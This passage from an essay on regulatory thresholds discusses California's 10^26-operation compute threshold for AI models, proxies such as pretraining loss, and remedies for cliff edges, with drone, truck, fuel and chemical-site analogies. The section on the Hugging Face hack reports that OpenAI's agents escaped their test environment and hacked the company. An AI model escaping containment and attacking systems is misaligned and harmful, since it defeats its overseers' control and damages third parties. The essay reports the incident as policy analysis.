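Since then, Anthropic has shown that a frontier model can fall below the higher threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in training methods.

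In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations in training. If so, California's threshold still covers the strongest models the company has released, but misses others that were among the best in the world when they came out.

#### Why this isn't evidence of avoidance

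A proxy can stop working without anyone trying to get around it. If a new training method produces the same model with a third of the compute, a model that would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 operations takes 0.8 × 10^26 and falls below California's threshold. The developer would adopt the method even without the law, because compute is expensive. Japan's 200-gram threshold for drones had a similar problem, since better batteries and motors changed what a light drone could do.

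A company cutting compute to escape the law would cut only as much as necessary, so its models would cluster just below 10^26 FLOPs. Anthropic says that many of its models used considerably less. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that the company had recommended since June that the threshold for large developers be lowered to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. A company deliberately staying under 10^26 would have little reason to propose this.

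This evidence comes from Anthropic itself, and it doesn't rule out avoidance at other companies. Outsiders can't run a bunching test because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, and Anthropic published a general statement rather than a figure for each model. The case resembles the Mavic Mini before DJI confirmed why it had built a 199-gram version, except that outsiders could weigh the drone but can't measure a model's training compute.

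#### The Hugging Face hack

McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the regulations. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked the company. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting.

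Lowering the compute threshold might not have been enough to change that. California's law requires developers to report a loss of control over a frontier model if it causes death or injury, and a hack can do serious damage without injuring anyone. An incident therefore has to pass two thresholds, one for the model and one for the harm.

#### Replacing one proxy with another

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies agree on limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the data but objected that the measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns tasks such as writing code by trial and error.

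Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149. Anthropic ran the capability tests under different settings, so small differences in score may mean little.

Kaplan also warned that a limit that covered only pretraining could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which might make models harder to align. This would resemble how Japanese carmakers responded to a fuel rule. They changed the weight of their cars, which the rule wasn't meant to influence, and made the cars more dangerous.

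### Lowering the worst case or changing the label

A cluster of products just below a threshold doesn't show whether the rule has failed, because makers may have got there by making their products less dangerous, which is the rule's purpose. The table sorts the responses above by their effect on the severity ceiling, and adds one for an AI agent.

| Response | Severity ceiling | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
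| DJI cuts a drone from 249 to 199 grams | Lower | 12 minutes less flight |
| A water plant switches from chlorine to bleach | Much lower | Possibly higher costs |
| A site divides its propane between two distant tanks | Lower | Expected harm may rise |
| A company buys trucks rated just under 26,001 pounds | Slightly lower | Drivers may have less training |
| A site describes two neighbouring tanks as two processes | Same | Fewer safety duties |
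| A developer gives an agent's delete tool a one-hour undo period and classes it as reversible | Same, unless someone checks within the hour | Fewer requests for approval |
| A carmaker adds weight to get an easier fuel target | Higher | More fuel burned |

The delete tool is a borderline case. Few people would notice a missing message within an hour, so the new class mostly means that the developer no longer has to interrupt the user. But the interruption may not have prevented much, since users approve most of these requests anyway.

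### Remedies for cliff edges

#### Duties that rise gradually

If the registration rule charged 25 cents for every gram above 250 instead of a flat $50 for exceeding 250 grams, a maker who wanted to build a 300-gram drone would gain $25 in value and pay $12.50, so they would build it. The empty band above 250 grams would disappear. If the charge were 60 cents a gram, more than the 50 cents a gram is worth, every maker would stop at 250 grams again.

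California could apply the same idea to test miles. The requirement at each stage could rise by about 6.4 miles for each pound above 10,000, reaching 500,000 miles at 80,000 pounds, instead of jumping tenfold at 10,001 pounds. This would greatly reduce the requirement for medium-sized trucks, so the state would have to decide whether it wanted that. A pilot's exam is harder to adjust this way because a pilot has either passed it or not.

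Replacing steps with a slope leaves some of the incentive in place. American fuel targets have no steps and become easier as a car's footprint, the area between its wheels, gets larger. Ito and Sallee argue that they still reward carmakers for making cars bigger. DieselNet's *Japan* reports that the Japanese government adopted its 2030 fuel targets in 2019. These follow a curve instead of steps, so adding a few kilograms to a car no longer gives its maker a large advantage, though each added kilogram still gives a small one.

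Ito and Sallee's simulations support another option, dropping weight from the rule and letting companies trade credits. One fuel target for all cars would be very costly for makers of large cars, but they could buy credits from companies that beat the target. Weight-based targets did better than a single target without trading, but a single target with trading did better than both.

#### Several criteria at once

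Adding criteria makes a rule harder to avoid if meeting any one of them triggers it, and easier to avoid if a product has to meet them all. British owners have to register a drone that weighs at least 250 grams, or at least 100 grams if it has a camera, so a camera drone reduced to 249 grams must still be registered. The strictest duties in California's AI law apply only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, so a company below either figure is exempt from them.

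Anthropic proposes replacing a single limit with several judgments: what a finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work. Developers would find it much harder to come in just under a threshold based on these judgments, but also harder to know in advance where the threshold was. Regulators would need far more expertise than they need to check a measurement against a single limit.

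#### Scheduled review

When a threshold no longer tracks the risk it stands for, the main remedy is regular review, since rules against avoidance don't help if developers aren't trying to avoid the threshold. California's law directs a state department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. Japan had no such schedule for its 200-gram threshold and changed it only after a successful product had shown the problem.

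Changing a threshold penalises companies that relied on the old one, as DJI did with its 199-gram drone. If manufacturers expect a threshold to fall again soon, they have less reason to spend money on meeting it, even when doing so would reduce the danger.

Regulators could also write the adjustment into the rule. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. They forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, while the fixed thresholds would cover more each year. The relative threshold would require companies to disclose the size of their largest runs, and it could miss a model that reached the frontier with a twentieth of the largest run's compute.

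#### Rules against splitting

Rules against splitting count related quantities together. Under the EU's Seveso directive on major industrial accidents, a site adds up its hazardous substances as percentages of their thresholds. A site with 60% of the threshold quantity of one toxic gas and 50% of another totals 110%, so the directive applies even though neither gas reaches its own threshold. California's AI law similarly counts compute from later training together with the first run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold of 10^26 operations by dividing training into stages.

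These rules depend on a good definition of which stocks to count together. The EPA asks whether one event could release both stocks. That test suits a worst-case rule but not one based on expected harm, since two distant propane tanks can endanger more people than one large tank. A regulator who cares about both worst-case and expected harm would have to count the two tanks separately when estimating the worst explosion, and together when estimating how often an explosion will happen.
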